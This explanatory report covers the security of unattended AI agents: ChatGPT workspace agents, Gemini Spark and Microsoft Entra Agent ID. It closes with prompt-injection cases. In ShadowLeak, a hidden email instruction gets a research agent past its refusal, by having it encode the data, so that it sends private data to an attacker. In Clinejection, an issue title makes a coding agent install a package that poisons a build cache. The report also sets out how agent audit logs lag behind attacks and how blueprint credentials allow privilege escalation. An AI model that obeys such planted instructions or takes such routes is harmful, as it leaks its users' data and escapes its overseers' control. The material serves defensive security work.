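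More people can also gain access to an agent without the builder noticing. An owner can share an agent with a workspace group, and access then follows the group's membership. Someone who later joins the support team automatically gets the invoice agent and, through it, access to the builder's mail. Colleagues with edit access can rewrite the agent's instructions and publish a new version. Some connections stay tied to the owner, so an editor may change what the agent does with the owner's mailbox.

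The agent keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT, but in Slack it keeps one for the whole channel. If it remembers a detail from the builder's mail after one person's question, that detail could turn up in its answer to someone else. A false claim could spread the same way, much as it did in the OpenClaw experiments, although there it came from the agent's own background reading.

OpenAI advises builders to use a service account where possible, which is an account set up for a job rather than a person. The finance department could create a mailbox for invoices, ask suppliers to write to it, and connect only that mailbox to the agent. The agent would then find nothing when asked the question about pay rises. But everyone who can use the agent could still learn about every invoice, including a law firm's bill for a confidential dispute, so the department should share the agent only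 with people it would allow to read the whole mailbox.

Administrators can control this centrally because publishing an agent with an agent-owned connection requires a separate permission. OpenAI recommends granting that permission only to people who understand the risk. That seems right, but a builder without the permission may well ask a colleague who has it to publish the agent, and the colleague may not check which mailbox the agent uses.

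A service account should also let the agent keep working after its builder leaves the company. When an administrator transfers a shared agent to a new owner, Google's Gemini Enterprise disables the agent's schedules and event triggers until the new owner turns them back on, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* (2026). This precaution gives the new owner a chance to check what the agent does and whose accounts it uses.

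### When a scheduled run needs approval

OpenAI sets write actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, to "Always ask" by default. The builder can change this to "Never ask", and some apps allow a separate choice for each kind of action. The default doesn't cover reading, so the colleague who asked about pay rises would see no approval prompt. If that colleague asked the agent to send an email from the builder's mailbox, a prompt would appear, but presumably to the colleague. The colleague has less reason than the builder to worry about what is sent under the builder's name.

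If the invoice agent tries to send a supplier a reminder at six in the morning, nobody is there to approve it, so the run has to wait. OpenAI doesn't explain how long a scheduled run will wait or whether it eventually stops. The nearest description is in OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs*, which covers runs that another program starts. Such a run can be "suspended", meaning that the agent is waiting for an outside action or tool, presumably including an approval. A suspended run hasn't finished or failed, and OpenAI mentions no time limit.

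The safest assumption is that a scheduled run behaves the same way and that the reminder won't go out until somebody opens the conversation. It's also unclear whether Tuesday's run starts normally while Monday's is still waiting. A team that starts its agent through the API can check whether a run is suspended, using a status feature that is still in beta. Its script should raise an alarm if a run stays suspended for, say, an hour, because checking only for failures wouldn't detect this.

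A program that calls the API can attach a key to each request. If it resends a request with the same key, OpenAI doesn't start a second run. Anthropic's equivalent lacks this protection. The program can also use a conversation key to make several runs continue one conversation. This is useful for following a complaint over several days, but an instruction planted in Monday's email would still be in the conversation on Thursday. Using a separate conversation key for each email thread would keep one supplier's text away from another's.

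If the mail app has separate settings for saving drafts and sending, a builder whose reminders get stuck every morning would do better to let the agent save drafts without asking, and keep the prompt for sending, than to choose "Never ask". Somebody in finance can then read the reminders at nine and send them from the mail program. This delays them by three hours, which hardly matters for an overdue invoice. OpenAI has a similar arrangement in its own sales team, where an agent leaves follow-up emails as drafts in the salesperson's inbox.

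### What action constraints can and can't limit

An action constraint is a fixed rule about what the agent may ask an app to do, so unlike approval, it doesn't depend on a person paying attention. For example, a builder can allow emails only to addresses at the company's domain, or let the agent read only one specific Google Doc. If planted text tells the agent to send the supplier list to an outside address, the email rule should block the request, even with approvals switched off.

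The rule applies to the request, not to the data the app returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder stops an agent from searching email for "confidential". The agent can still search for "invoice" and receive the whole of any matching email, even one that contains the word "confidential". Banning search terms is therefore a weak way to protect a mailbox, since nobody can list every innocent search that might return something private.

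Constraints work better when the request identifies everything the agent will receive or affect. A rule can check an email's recipients because they are listed in the request. Similarly, a request for one specific document doesn't give the agent access to the rest of the drive, although anyone who edits that document still controls what the agent reads. For the invoice agent, a rule on recipients would stop most leaks by email to outsiders. But no rule on searches would reliably keep pay rises out of the results, so the builder would still need the separate mailbox.

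The builder writes each constraint in ordinary language, and ChatGPT turns it into a rule that the builder should review carefully. A constraint like "only email people at our company" should also cover CC and BCC recipients, and the builder should test that it does. Constraints are available only for some apps. Administrators can also limit requests across the workspace, which suits rules that every agent should follow.

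The domain rule also blocks the reminders, which go to suppliers. The builder could allow the suppliers' domains, but each one gives a misled agent another place to send data. If the agent only drafts the reminders and people send them, it doesn't need permission to email suppliers.

### What the exported logs record

Companies on ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans can export detailed logs of what their agents do. As of April 2026, the logs covered:

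- the creation, completion and failure of runs, and events in the life of the agent itself
- messages the agent wrote
- calls to connected apps, both when the agent requested them and when they finished
- how the system settled which login to use for an app
- the use of skills
- changes to schedules and other triggers
- anything the agent read from, wrote to or deleted from its memory

This is much more useful than a list of runs marked "succeeded". If a supplier receives a strange email from the builder's account, an investigator can look for the run that sent it, what else the agent did during that run, and whether it saved anything to memory that could affect the next one. OpenAI lists only metadata for app calls, so the investigator may have to open the email in Gmail.

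The logs come as files that nobody can alter, each covering roughly ten minutes. OpenAI states that 99% of events reach a log within 30 minutes and describes this as suitable for spotting failures and unusual behaviour quickly. That is quick for an audit, but a misled agent can finish in much less than 30 minutes.

Suppose the builder has turned off approval for emails and set no constraint, and a supplier's message contains a planted instruction. The company's monitoring software collects new logs every 15 minutes.

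| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6:00 | The scheduled run starts |
| 6:01 | The agent reads the supplier's message |
| 6:03 | The agent emails the supplier list to the attacker |
| 6:05 | The run ends |
| About 6:10 | The ten-minute period covered by the log file ends |
| By 6:33 | The log includes the email, in 99% of cases |
| By 6:48 | The monitoring software has collected the entry and can raise an alarm |

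The alarm could come up to 45 minutes after the email and 43 minutes after the run ended. Collecting logs every minute would shorten that delay by only 14 minutes. Even with no other delay, the log entry probably couldn't arrive until its ten-minute period had ended, and by then the list had already been sent. A recipient rule would have blocked the email at 6:03, and an approval prompt would at least have held it until someone reviewed it.

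Administrators can still use the logs to prevent later harm. An administrator who sees the alarm at 6:48 can suspend the agent before the next morning's run or remove a planted claim from its memory. The logs are more useful for a run that lasts several hours, because the agent may still be working when the first entries arrive. The administrator will be too late to stop the suspicious action that raised the alarm, but may be able to stop later ones.

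An entry can appear in the logs more than once, so two records of an email don't necessarily mean that the agent sent two. Each event has an identifier that investigators can use to remove duplicates. In a run with 100 entries, at least one could easily take more than half an hour to appear, so the first copy of the log may be incomplete. As of June 2026, OpenAI kept the logs for 30 days. A company that discovers a leak after two months will have them only if it saved its own copies, which monitoring products such as Elastic can collect continuously.

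The exported copies need protection too, since the agent's messages may quote the mailbox. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, only a workspace owner can grant access to conversation messages. ChatGPT Business customers can build the same agents but don't get these exports. Each agent's analytics show how many times it has run and how many people have used it, which wouldn't help much after a leak. Business customers therefore have even more reason to get the account and the constraints right at the start.

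### Where Gemini Spark runs and what it keeps

Google announced Spark in May 2026 as a personal agent that works around the clock. According to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), Ultra subscribers could use it in most countries by July, though not in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan were getting it in the United States. Google still calls it an experimental feature in early development.

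As of October 2026, Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* states that Spark can use a remote browser and a remote computer in Google's cloud, as well as Chrome on the user's own machine. On a Mac, it can also work with files the user has given it permission to use. If a task starts in the user's Chrome and the user closes the laptop, Spark may continue in the remote browser. The Stop button in Chrome's side panel ends only the browsing there. Spark then tries to find another way to continue the task, possibly through the remote browser. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press a different Stop button in Spark itself.

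Between tasks, Google saves files and other data on Spark's remote computer, along with the remote browser's cookies, including those that keep the user signed in to websites. This spares the user from logging in again, but a program that a planted instruction got Spark to install may also still be there for later tasks. Google warns that an attacker could run code on the machine to keep stealing data, and suggests deleting what the remote browser and computer have saved. A Claude cloud task doesn't have this problem because it starts on a fresh virtual machine.

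Google described a different design for businesses. In *Everything Google Cloud customers need to know coming out of Google I/O*, Thomas Kurian (2026), who runs Google Cloud, promised that each task would run in a new, isolated virtual machine that disappears afterwards. He also wrote that the agent would never directly receive the user's credentials, and that all its traffic would pass through a gateway that enforces the customer's rules against data loss. Such a gateway can inspect the content of outgoing traffic, which an allowlist can't do. It would probably catch a list of card numbers more easily than a confidential plan written in ordinary sentences.

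Even with a fresh machine, one task could still pass information to the next. Kurian also promotes Spark's ability to learn a user's preferences and new skills, which must be stored outside the temporary machine. If a misled agent saved a bad instruction as a skill, the instruction would remain after the machine was deleted.

The two designs are easy to confuse because they share a name. The day after the announcement, Willison (2026), in *20th May 2026*, looked for Spark's defences against prompt injection and found the best information in Kurian's post for business customers. On the consumer help page, Google now describes the danger and its own safeguards, but it doesn't promise a new machine for each task. Someone who pays for Spark personally shouldn't assume they have the business version's protections.

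It is also unclear how widely the business version is available. Kurian wrote in May that it would reach customers soon, but Google Cloud's release notes from August to 22 October have no entry for Spark. In October, *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) reported that Google had introduced another business agent, called Gemini agent, in a private preview. It works across Google Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365. A company considering either product may want to ask Google which of the May promises apply to that product.

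### What Spark can read

Spark has access to much more of a person's life than the invoice agent does. Depending on what the user has connected, the consumer version can use:

- Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Keep and Tasks
- contacts, including those from signed-in devices, and Google Photos
- YouTube, Maps and Google's other search services
- the user's location, chats with Gemini, and what Google calls Personal Intelligence
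- apps from other companies, including ones the user connects through a server address

Spark can also open any site where the user is signed in through their own Chrome. With permission, it can log in to other sites using passwords saved in Chrome.

Google treats Workspace as one connected service, so a user who wants a morning calendar summary appears to give Spark access to mail and documents too. To write the summary, Spark has to read invitations, which anyone can send, so an outsider could get text to an agent that can also search the user's mail. Spark could then pass private information to a website it visits during a task, and Google warns that Spark may choose which sites to use. Google says Spark restricts browsing to sites and actions relevant to the task, which should help, but it gives no figures for how often this stops an attack.

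### Which actions Spark confirms

Google designed Spark to ask before certain actions. These were the rules for the consumer version as of October 2026:

| Action | What Spark does |
|---|---|
| Sending a message, making a purchase or submitting a web form | Asks first |
| Changing the user's data | Generally asks first |
| Bulk changes to private entries in Google Tasks | Can go ahead without asking |
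| Editing a shared document, spreadsheet or presentation | Shows the planned edits and asks |
| Starting a task that involves web browsing | Asks, after choosing which sites to use |
| Signing in with a Google account | Asks first |
| Entering a password or payment details | May ask the user to take control of the browser |

Google lists no confirmation for reading connected mail or files. The exception for Google Tasks is small, but it could still disrupt a user's week. If a user schedules a Friday clean-up of finished tasks and Spark misjudges which ones are finished, it can delete reminders in bulk before the user sees anything. Google advises users to review the request before submitting it, but this helps less with a scheduled task because the user writes the request once and the list changes every week.

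Spark asks the user to confirm its browsing plan before it opens the pages, so the approval can't take account of any instructions planted on them. If Spark later tries to send a message or submit a form, it should ask again. That protection depends largely on Spark correctly identifying such actions before it takes them, and on the user reading the prompt more carefully than Claude Code's users read theirs.

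Spark's schedules run at set times or in response to events, such as a delayed flight. Google warns that if one runs while the user is offline, the user "may not be able to stop Gemini from completing an unintended action". It advises against scheduling anything the user considers sensitive and calls active supervision the most important protection. Following this advice rules out much of what people would want an always-on agent to do with their mail.

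According to the help page, some scheduled tasks may need confirmation, and Google sends notifications when Spark needs input. As with OpenAI's agents, it is unclear how long a scheduled task waits for an answer. A task in the remote browser stops when a website asks for a login and waits until the user takes over. Spark also skips a scheduled run if 15 tasks are already running. If tasks waiting for the user count towards the 15, a few weeks of unanswered requests for input could stop every schedule on the account.

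A daily news digest is a good use of a Spark schedule, particularly if the user disconnects Workspace first. Spark reads public pages and writes a summary. An instruction planted on one of those pages could distort the summary, but with Workspace disconnected, it couldn't make Spark steal mail through that connection. Clearing the remote browser's saved logins beforehand removes another way into the user's accounts. The user would have to give up Spark's help with email, or reconnect Workspace for tasks they intend to watch.

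Switching Spark off after a suspicious run deletes the data on the remote browser and computer, which should remove anything an attacker installed there. But it only pauses the schedules, which resume automatically when the user switches Spark back on. The user should therefore pause any doubtful schedule as soon as Spark is back on, and check every schedule and skill for changes before relying on Spark again.

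## Microsoft Entra Agent ID: giving an unattended agent its own account

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own account in the company directory, whereas ChatGPT workspace agents and Gemini Spark often work through people's own accounts. Many companies already use that directory, Entra ID, to hold their employees' accounts and control what each employee can open. Agent ID was generally available by 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026).

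Microsoft lets companies connect agents built on non-Microsoft platforms, such as Amazon's Bedrock, but the account is useful only with services that accept Entra logins. Suppose the team builds its own version of the bug sorter and keeps its bug reports in an internal tracker that accepts Entra logins. At two every morning, the agent has to prove its identity to the tracker when no developer is awake to log in.

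### The blueprint, the agent identity and the user account

The team first creates a blueprint, a template for one or more agents. The blueprint holds the credentials, which can be a secret (in effect a password), a certificate or a managed identity. With a managed identity, Microsoft's cloud stores the credential and replaces it regularly, so developers don't have to handle it. Microsoft prefers this option and warns against using secrets in production.

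The team then uses the blueprint to create an agent identity for the bug sorter. As Microsoft explains, an agent identity has no credentials of its own. It holds permissions, in this case to read reports and set labels. The team could create another agent identity from the same blueprint, with different permissions, for an agent that drafts release notes.

Some services work only with accounts that resemble a person's, so the team can add a user account to the agent identity. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, a developer page written for a preview, describes a user account that has its own mailbox and file storage and appears in the organisation chart. Colleagues can mention it in Teams. The account has no password, and only its agent identity can use it. Deleting the agent identity also deletes the user account.

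Microsoft advises against using an ordinary employee account for the agent because security policies designed for people don't work properly on agents, and automatic clean-ups of employee accounts can remove an agent's access by mistake.

Each agent also has people responsible for it. Owners handle its technical configuration. Sponsors make business decisions about it, such as whether the company still needs it, but have no technical control.

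### Three ways to sign in

The bug sorter can sign in as itself, using an exchange in two steps. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes how this works:

1. The agent's software sends Entra the blueprint's credential and specifies which agent identity it wants to use. Entra returns an exchange token, called T1, which is good only for the next step.
2. The software sends T1 back to Entra, this time as the bug sorter, and asks for access to the tracker. Entra checks that T1 came from the bug sorter's own blueprint and returns an access token.

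The tracker receives the access token but never the blueprint's credential. The token carries only the bug sorter's permissions, even if another agent under the same blueprint can do more. In tests by Compass Security, a Swiss security company, access tokens lasted about 10 or 20 minutes, so a longer run needs new ones. Microsoft supplies a companion program that handles these exchanges in a separate container. If the agent can't get into that container, the program works much like a credential proxy.

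An agent that prepares a morning briefing from a developer's calendar needs the developer's rights, so it signs in on the developer's behalf. In Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, the developer first logs in to an ordinary app, which passes the resulting token to the agent's software. The software obtains T1 as before and sends both tokens to Entra, which returns an access token that lets the agent read the calendar as the developer. The agent can't open a login page or ask for consent, so an administrator has to approve the permissions on the blueprint beforehand. A refresh token then lets the agent regain access each morning without the developer logging in again.

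An agent that answers email from its own mailbox uses its user account. This takes one more token exchange, according to Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol*. The software exchanges T1 for another token, T2, and then sends both to Entra with the name of the user account. No person has to log in. The agent can use only the delegated permissions granted to its agent identity, even if the user account could otherwise access more.

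Signing in as itself is the best choice for the bug sorter because it doesn't need anyone's private data and its work shouldn't depend on one developer's login. Microsoft lists scheduled tasks among the uses for this method. The team needs to add a user account only if the nightly summary has to come from the agent's own mailbox or go to a service that requires a user.

### What the log shows

After a nightly run, Entra's sign-in log contains an entry for the bug sorter, not for the developer who built it. The log doesn't record what the agent did after signing in. If a bug report has a strange label, an investigator can trace it to the bug sorter only if the tracker saved the agent's ID with that change. Otherwise, the investigator will know only that the bug sorter was signed in at the time.

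Agent sign-ins can appear in any of Entra's four sign-in logs because agents sometimes use their own rights and sometimes a user's. An "Is Agent" filter finds them. Entra also logs directory changes. When someone creates an agent identity, the entry reads "Add service principal", as it would for ordinary software, and a separate field marks the new identity as an agent. Another field gives the blueprint's ID, which lets an investigator find other agents that share the blueprint.

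Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alert rules don't recognise the new values in these fields that mark agents. A company that adopts Agent ID without updating its rules could log an attack in full but receive no alert.

### How one blueprint can expose every agent under it

The blueprint holds the credentials for all its agents, so anyone who obtains them can sign in as any of those agents. Compass Security pointed out this risk in June 2026. If the team has put the bug sorter and an agent that manages employee accounts under one blueprint, someone who steals the credentials can sign in as both.

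The attacker may not need to steal a credential, because a blueprint's owner can add a new one. In Compass's demonstration, an attacker who has taken over an owner's account adds a secret that is valid for a year and uses it to sign in as an agent that can assign directory roles. As that agent, the attacker makes the owner's account a Global Administrator, with control over the whole directory. The log would presumably attribute the change to the agent, since it records the account that acted, not the person controlling it.

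Using a managed identity removes the secret someone might leave in a configuration file, but it doesn't stop a blueprint's owner from adding another credential. So the team should protect the owners' accounts as carefully as the most powerful agent under the blueprint. It should also give agents with very different powers separate blueprints, because a blueprint can sign in only as its own agents.

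An administrator can restrict all the agents that share a blueprint by applying one security policy to it. This is a good reason to group similar agents, such as fifty copies of the bug sorter for fifty teams, but not to add the agent that manages employee accounts.

### Microsoft's limits on powerful roles

Microsoft doesn't allow an agent to hold the Global Administrator role, but Compass's demonstration worked because the agent could still give that role to somebody else. Agents can hold some other powerful roles, including Exchange Administrator, which controls the company's email system. Compass found no restrictions on roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where an agent could even be an Owner.

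Compass also tried to give an agent 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Microsoft blocked 97 of them, or about 9%. Many of the other 944 are probably harmless, but Compass considers six dangerous enough to threaten the whole directory. In one case, Microsoft blocked a permission to change every application in the directory but allowed a similar one that lets an agent add credentials to existing applications. An agent with that permission could add a password to a more powerful application and then sign in as it.

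Other results were more reassuring. Compass ran about 460 tests of who could change blueprints and agents, and only 60 attempts succeeded. Administrators who manage ordinary applications couldn't take over agents, and sponsors could only add more sponsors.

Agents from outside vendors bring another risk. The vendor keeps the blueprint and its credentials in its own directory. Once a customer approves a set of permissions, anyone with those credentials can enter the customer's directory, create new agents there and, if the blueprint allows it, pass the approved permissions on to them. Stolen credentials from one vendor could therefore affect many customers. An attacker can also pose as a vendor and send an administrator a link that asks for approval.

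These inherited permissions don't appear on the agent's own record, so an administrator who checks only that record may think the agent can do very little. The administrator also has to check the blueprint and what the company has approved for it.

Compass did the work in about two weeks and didn't consider Conditional Access, an Entra feature that lets a company set rules for blocking sign-ins. Such rules might stop some of these attacks. Microsoft may also have changed its list of blocked permissions since June, so a company should test its own setup before relying on the 97 or the 944.

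### A standing grant that can't act by itself

Entra's exchange doesn't tie the blueprint's credential to the bug sorter's schedule, so a thief could use it at noon as easily as at 2am. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a system called AgentBound that adds this kind of limit.

The owner signs a standing delegation, which specifies the agent, the most it may do, how often it may run and when the grant expires. Before each run, a separate service checks this document and issues a task delegation, a short-lived permission for that run alone, which may be narrower than the standing one. The tracker wouldn't accept the standing delegation itself as permission.

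For the bug sorter, the developer might sign a standing delegation that covers labels and owners, allows one run a night and expires on 31 March. On Tuesday at 2am, the service would issue a ten-minute permission for that night's reports. If the developer withdraws the delegation on Wednesday afternoon, the service would issue no permission that night. Any copy of Tuesday's permission would already have expired.

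The task delegation also points to the latest version of the owner's rules. If the developer decides on Wednesday that the agent may no longer change security bugs, that night's run has to follow the new rule, and nobody has to set up the agent again.

AgentBound then checks each action against the agent's permissions, the owner's rules and a description of what the action does in the service, such as whether anyone can undo it. Each check can permit the action, hold it for review or deny it, and AgentBound applies the strictest result. A human reviewer can't override a missing permission. An action that the rules hold for review at 2am would still have to wait for a person.

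Kaul and colleagues report no test results. They define a benchmark that would measure how often AgentBound reaches the right decision and how many forbidden actions get through, and they promise results and code later. The standing delegation is sensible, but nobody has yet shown that it works at scale or how much it slows an agent down.

The design also depends on the service that issues the permissions. An attacker who takes over that service or its signing keys could presumably issue permissions at will, much as someone with a blueprint's credentials can sign in as its agents. AgentBound also doesn't detect prompt injection. If a planted instruction gets the bug sorter to mislabel a report, AgentBound will permit the change as long as the owner's rules allow the agent to change labels.

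### A leaked token that lasts 90 days or 10 minutes

Suppose the bug sorter's token leaks, the thief can make one request a second, and the team notices and revokes the agent's access after 14 days. These figures are illustrative, not measurements:

| How the thief gets the token | 90-day token | 10-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it the moment Entra issues it | 14 days of access, about 1.2 million requests | 10 minutes of access, 600 requests |
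| Finds it in a log file six hours later | Nearly 14 days, about 1.2 million requests | No access |
| Copies a new one every night | 14 days, about 1.2 million requests | 2 hours 20 minutes in total, 8,400 requests |

Tokens often end up in logs and configuration files. A thief may find them there long after the run, but a 10-minute token will have expired by then.

A short token lifetime helps much less against a thief who is inside the agent's machine. If the tracker returns 100 reports per request, the thief can copy 60,000 reports with 600 requests, and can delete an important report with one. So the team still has to limit what the token permits. The short lifetime also gives no protection if the thief has the blueprint's secret, which can be used to request new tokens until someone removes the secret.

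### Where the standards work stands

NIST was still gathering opinions on agent identity in late 2026. Its February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a November conference session. The session was to cover a planned project to demonstrate the technology, but NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible for the project, still describes it as only a possibility.

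*Back to the Future*, an August NIST post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, argues that companies are repeating old mistakes with agents, such as sharing passwords and handing out keys that work for months. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a follow-up post in October, covered the principles such systems should follow.

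In the February paper, Booth and colleagues left open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. Entra and AgentBound both keep the identity fixed and make the permission temporary, which seems better for a nightly job. If the bug sorter had a new identity every night, an investigator would have to piece together its history from dozens of accounts.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has several early drafts on the subject. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed one discussed here, explains how to combine existing protocols and proposes no new one. Its writers work at companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Okta. According to the draft, agents should have short-lived credentials, and the language model itself must never have access to them. When an agent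 acts for a user, the access token should identify both, and the audit log should record both along with the action and the decision to allow it.

The draft also requires the server that issues tokens to confirm a user's approval, for example through a notification on the user's phone. Clicking "allow" in the agent's own app isn't enough, which would stop a misled agent from treating that click as permission. But Kasselman and colleagues concede that the existing standard for such notifications doesn't fit approvals in the middle of a run, which is when an overnight agent would usually need approval.

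Another draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), comes from Alibaba. It combines several OAuth extensions and covers evidence of what the user agreed to and tasks that pass from one agent to another. Both drafts date from July 2026 and lapse in early January 2027 unless someone renews or replaces them. A company can already adopt their advice on short-lived tokens, but shouldn't expect products to follow either draft exactly.

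### Choosing between the agent's account and the user's rights

Giving the bug sorter its own account makes its work easy to trace and stop. The advantage of delegated access is that it changes with the person's job. If the developer moves to another team and loses access to a project, the agent loses it too. If the developer leaves the company and an administrator closes their account, the agent's access should also end, even if nobody remembers that the agent exists.

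An agent's own account has no such natural end. Somebody might let the bug sorter export customer data for a one-off report in March and forget to remove the permission. If the agent has a user account, it can also gain access through groups. Microsoft allows these accounts in dynamic groups, which add members automatically based on details such as department, so a profile change could give the agent access nobody intended. By the time the developer leaves in June, the bug sorter may have far more access than its job requires, and it will keep running every night.

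Cost may not prompt anyone to remove abandoned agent identities, because an agent identity needs no licence of its own and so adds no charge to the bill. A user account with a mailbox does need a Microsoft 365 licence, which gives the finance department some reason to ask about it.

Entra's requirement for a sponsor should help with orphaned accounts, but a sponsor may not know about the agent. In Compass's demonstration of a malicious vendor, the attacker created an agent in the victim's directory and needed only the username of someone in that directory to list them as its sponsor. The demonstration includes no step where that person agrees. A company should therefore regularly ask sponsors whether they know about their agents and still need them.

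Old accounts also put the owners of other agents at risk. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent trying to complete a task may find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access. This may be hard to detect from the log. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners warn that a compromised agent with too many permissions can approve payments or take data while its audit log entries look legitimate.

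For work on one person's data, such as the calendar briefing, it is still better for the agent to sign in on that person's behalf. Entra's version avoids some of the confusion about who acted, because the agent uses its own identity in the exchange along with the user's token. But the calendar service has to record both identities, or its log will still show only the developer.

The bug sorter serves a whole team and should have its own agent identity, with permission only to read reports and set labels and owners. The team should name two sponsors, so that someone is still responsible for the agent if one leaves, and give its access an end date. Entra's access packages, which bundle permissions and can expire, work for agent identities too. If the bug sorter's access expires in March and nobody renews it, the sorting stops, and anyone who still needs the agent will notice the next morning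 that the summary is missing.

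## Planted instructions: attacks on agents that read email and GitHub unattended

Narrow permissions alone wouldn't keep the bug sorter safe. In December 2025 the team behind Cline, an open-source coding tool, set up a similar agent on GitHub. It could read the repository and write to bug reports but couldn't push code. About eight weeks later, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline, most likely after getting in through that agent.

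That attack changed software on other people's computers. Security researchers demonstrated two other attacks, one on ChatGPT's research agent and one on three coding agents that work on GitHub, and reported no victims.

### ShadowLeak: mail that left from OpenAI's servers

OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025. In this ChatGPT mode, an agent spends five to 30 minutes reading web pages and documents, then writes a report answering the user's question. If the user has connected Gmail, the agent can also read their email. *ShadowLeak*, a September 2025 account by the security company Radware, explains how a single email could make the agent send private data to an attacker.

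The attacker sends the victim an ordinary-looking email with instructions hidden in it, for example as white text on a white background. The attack starts when the victim asks Deep Research to go through the day's mail. The agent reads the attacker's email along with a genuine one from the HR department. It copies an employee's name and address from the HR email and opens a URL that contains them. The attacker owns the server at that URL and can read the data from the request. The victim gets no approval prompt and sees no sign of the leak.

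In Radware's first attempts, the agent refused to send personal data to an outside address, even when the email presented this as the user's own wish. The researchers then found out which tool the agent used to open web pages and wrote their instructions around it. Telling the agent to retry after errors helped, but it sometimes opened the address without the data. Finally, they told the agent to encode the data first, claiming this would protect it. The data then passed through the checks on outgoing requests as a meaningless string, and the attack worked every time in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran.

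The data left from OpenAI's servers and never passed through the victim's computer, so the inspection many companies do of traffic leaving their own networks would not have detected it. In earlier attacks on AI assistants, data leaked when the user's app loaded an image from the attacker's address. Some apps load images only from trusted sites, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages Deep Research could open.

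Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and confirmed the fix on 3 September. The attack remained possible for about seven weeks after the report, and for an unknown time before it. The only measured harm is the leak in Radware's own tests. No real victims are known, but this is only weak evidence that there were none, because a victim's company would have had little chance of noticing the attack.

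OpenAI's change isn't public. Radware suggests that companies strip hidden text from mail before an agent reads it, but considers this much less effective than monitoring whether the agent's actions match the user's request. Radware sells a product for protecting agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It is probably right about hidden text, though, because an attacker can write the instructions in plain view in a long email that nobody will read closely.

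ShadowLeak worked only if the victim asked for a report on the right day. With an agent that reads the same mailbox every morning, the attacker would not have to wait for that request.

### How an issue title could lead to Cline's release tokens

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs for a repository on GitHub's machines. From 21 December 2025, one of Cline's jobs started Claude Code whenever somebody opened an issue, which is GitHub's name for a bug report or request. The agent was supposed to give a first response to save the maintainers some work.

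According to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start the job, which copied the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt. Cline's job put the title among the real instructions, whereas Anthropic's cloud tasks now label text from a trigger as untrusted. Claude also had a command shell, so an attacker could write a title telling it to install a software package. During installation, the package could run a program of the attacker's choice before Claude could inspect it. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, tried this with Claude Opus 4.5, and it worked every time. According to Khan's statement in the AI Incident Database, the tests used a copy of the repository, not Cline's own.

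The job held little worth stealing. It had a key for Anthropic's API and a GitHub token with limited rights. The tokens for publishing Cline were in a different job, which released a nightly version at about 2am UTC. But GitHub lets a repository's jobs share a cache, a store of files that they can reuse instead of downloading them again, and an attacker could use it to get from one job to the other:

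1. The attacker's program, running in the issue-sorting job, fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk. Since a policy change in November 2025, GitHub responds by immediately deleting the entries that jobs have used least recently.
2. The program saves tampered packages under the names that the nightly job will look for.
3. At 2am, the nightly job loads these packages. They run with access to the publishing tokens and send them to the attacker.

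Cline's separate tokens for nightly releases gave it no protection because they could also publish ordinary releases. Editor extension stores tie a token to the publisher, and Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release.

Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times over the next five weeks, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

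Cline also began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token, according to its *Post-mortem* (2026). The team checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. The next day, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have valid credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced everything.

At 3:26am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change to its behaviour was an added step that installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

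### How much harm the Cline attack did

Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports the security company StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. Automated systems probably made some of these downloads, so the number of people affected may be lower. Microsoft noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. In The Hacker News (2026), Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs rates the overall impact as low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the added step didn't start its background service.

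Cline found no stolen user data and no unauthorised version of its editor extension, which had passed five million installs. It had successfully replaced the extension's tokens on 9 February. Before then, anyone with the tokens could have sent malicious code to every developer whose copy updated automatically, and the code would have run with that developer's access. The damage also stayed small because the attacker chose a harmless payload.

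The attack probably began with a planted instruction, though this isn't certain. Cline's issue-sorting agent is by far the most likely entry point because it let any stranger run code alongside the nightly jobs. Khan noticed strange failures in those jobs between 31 January and 3 February that looked like the work of Khan's own publicly available cache-tampering tool. Khan calls the agent the most obvious entry point, but not a confirmed one. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* treats it as established and adds that the attacker had found Khan's test before Khan published the details. Cline's post-mortem explains how an attacker could have used the agent, but doesn't identify a GitHub issue that did so.

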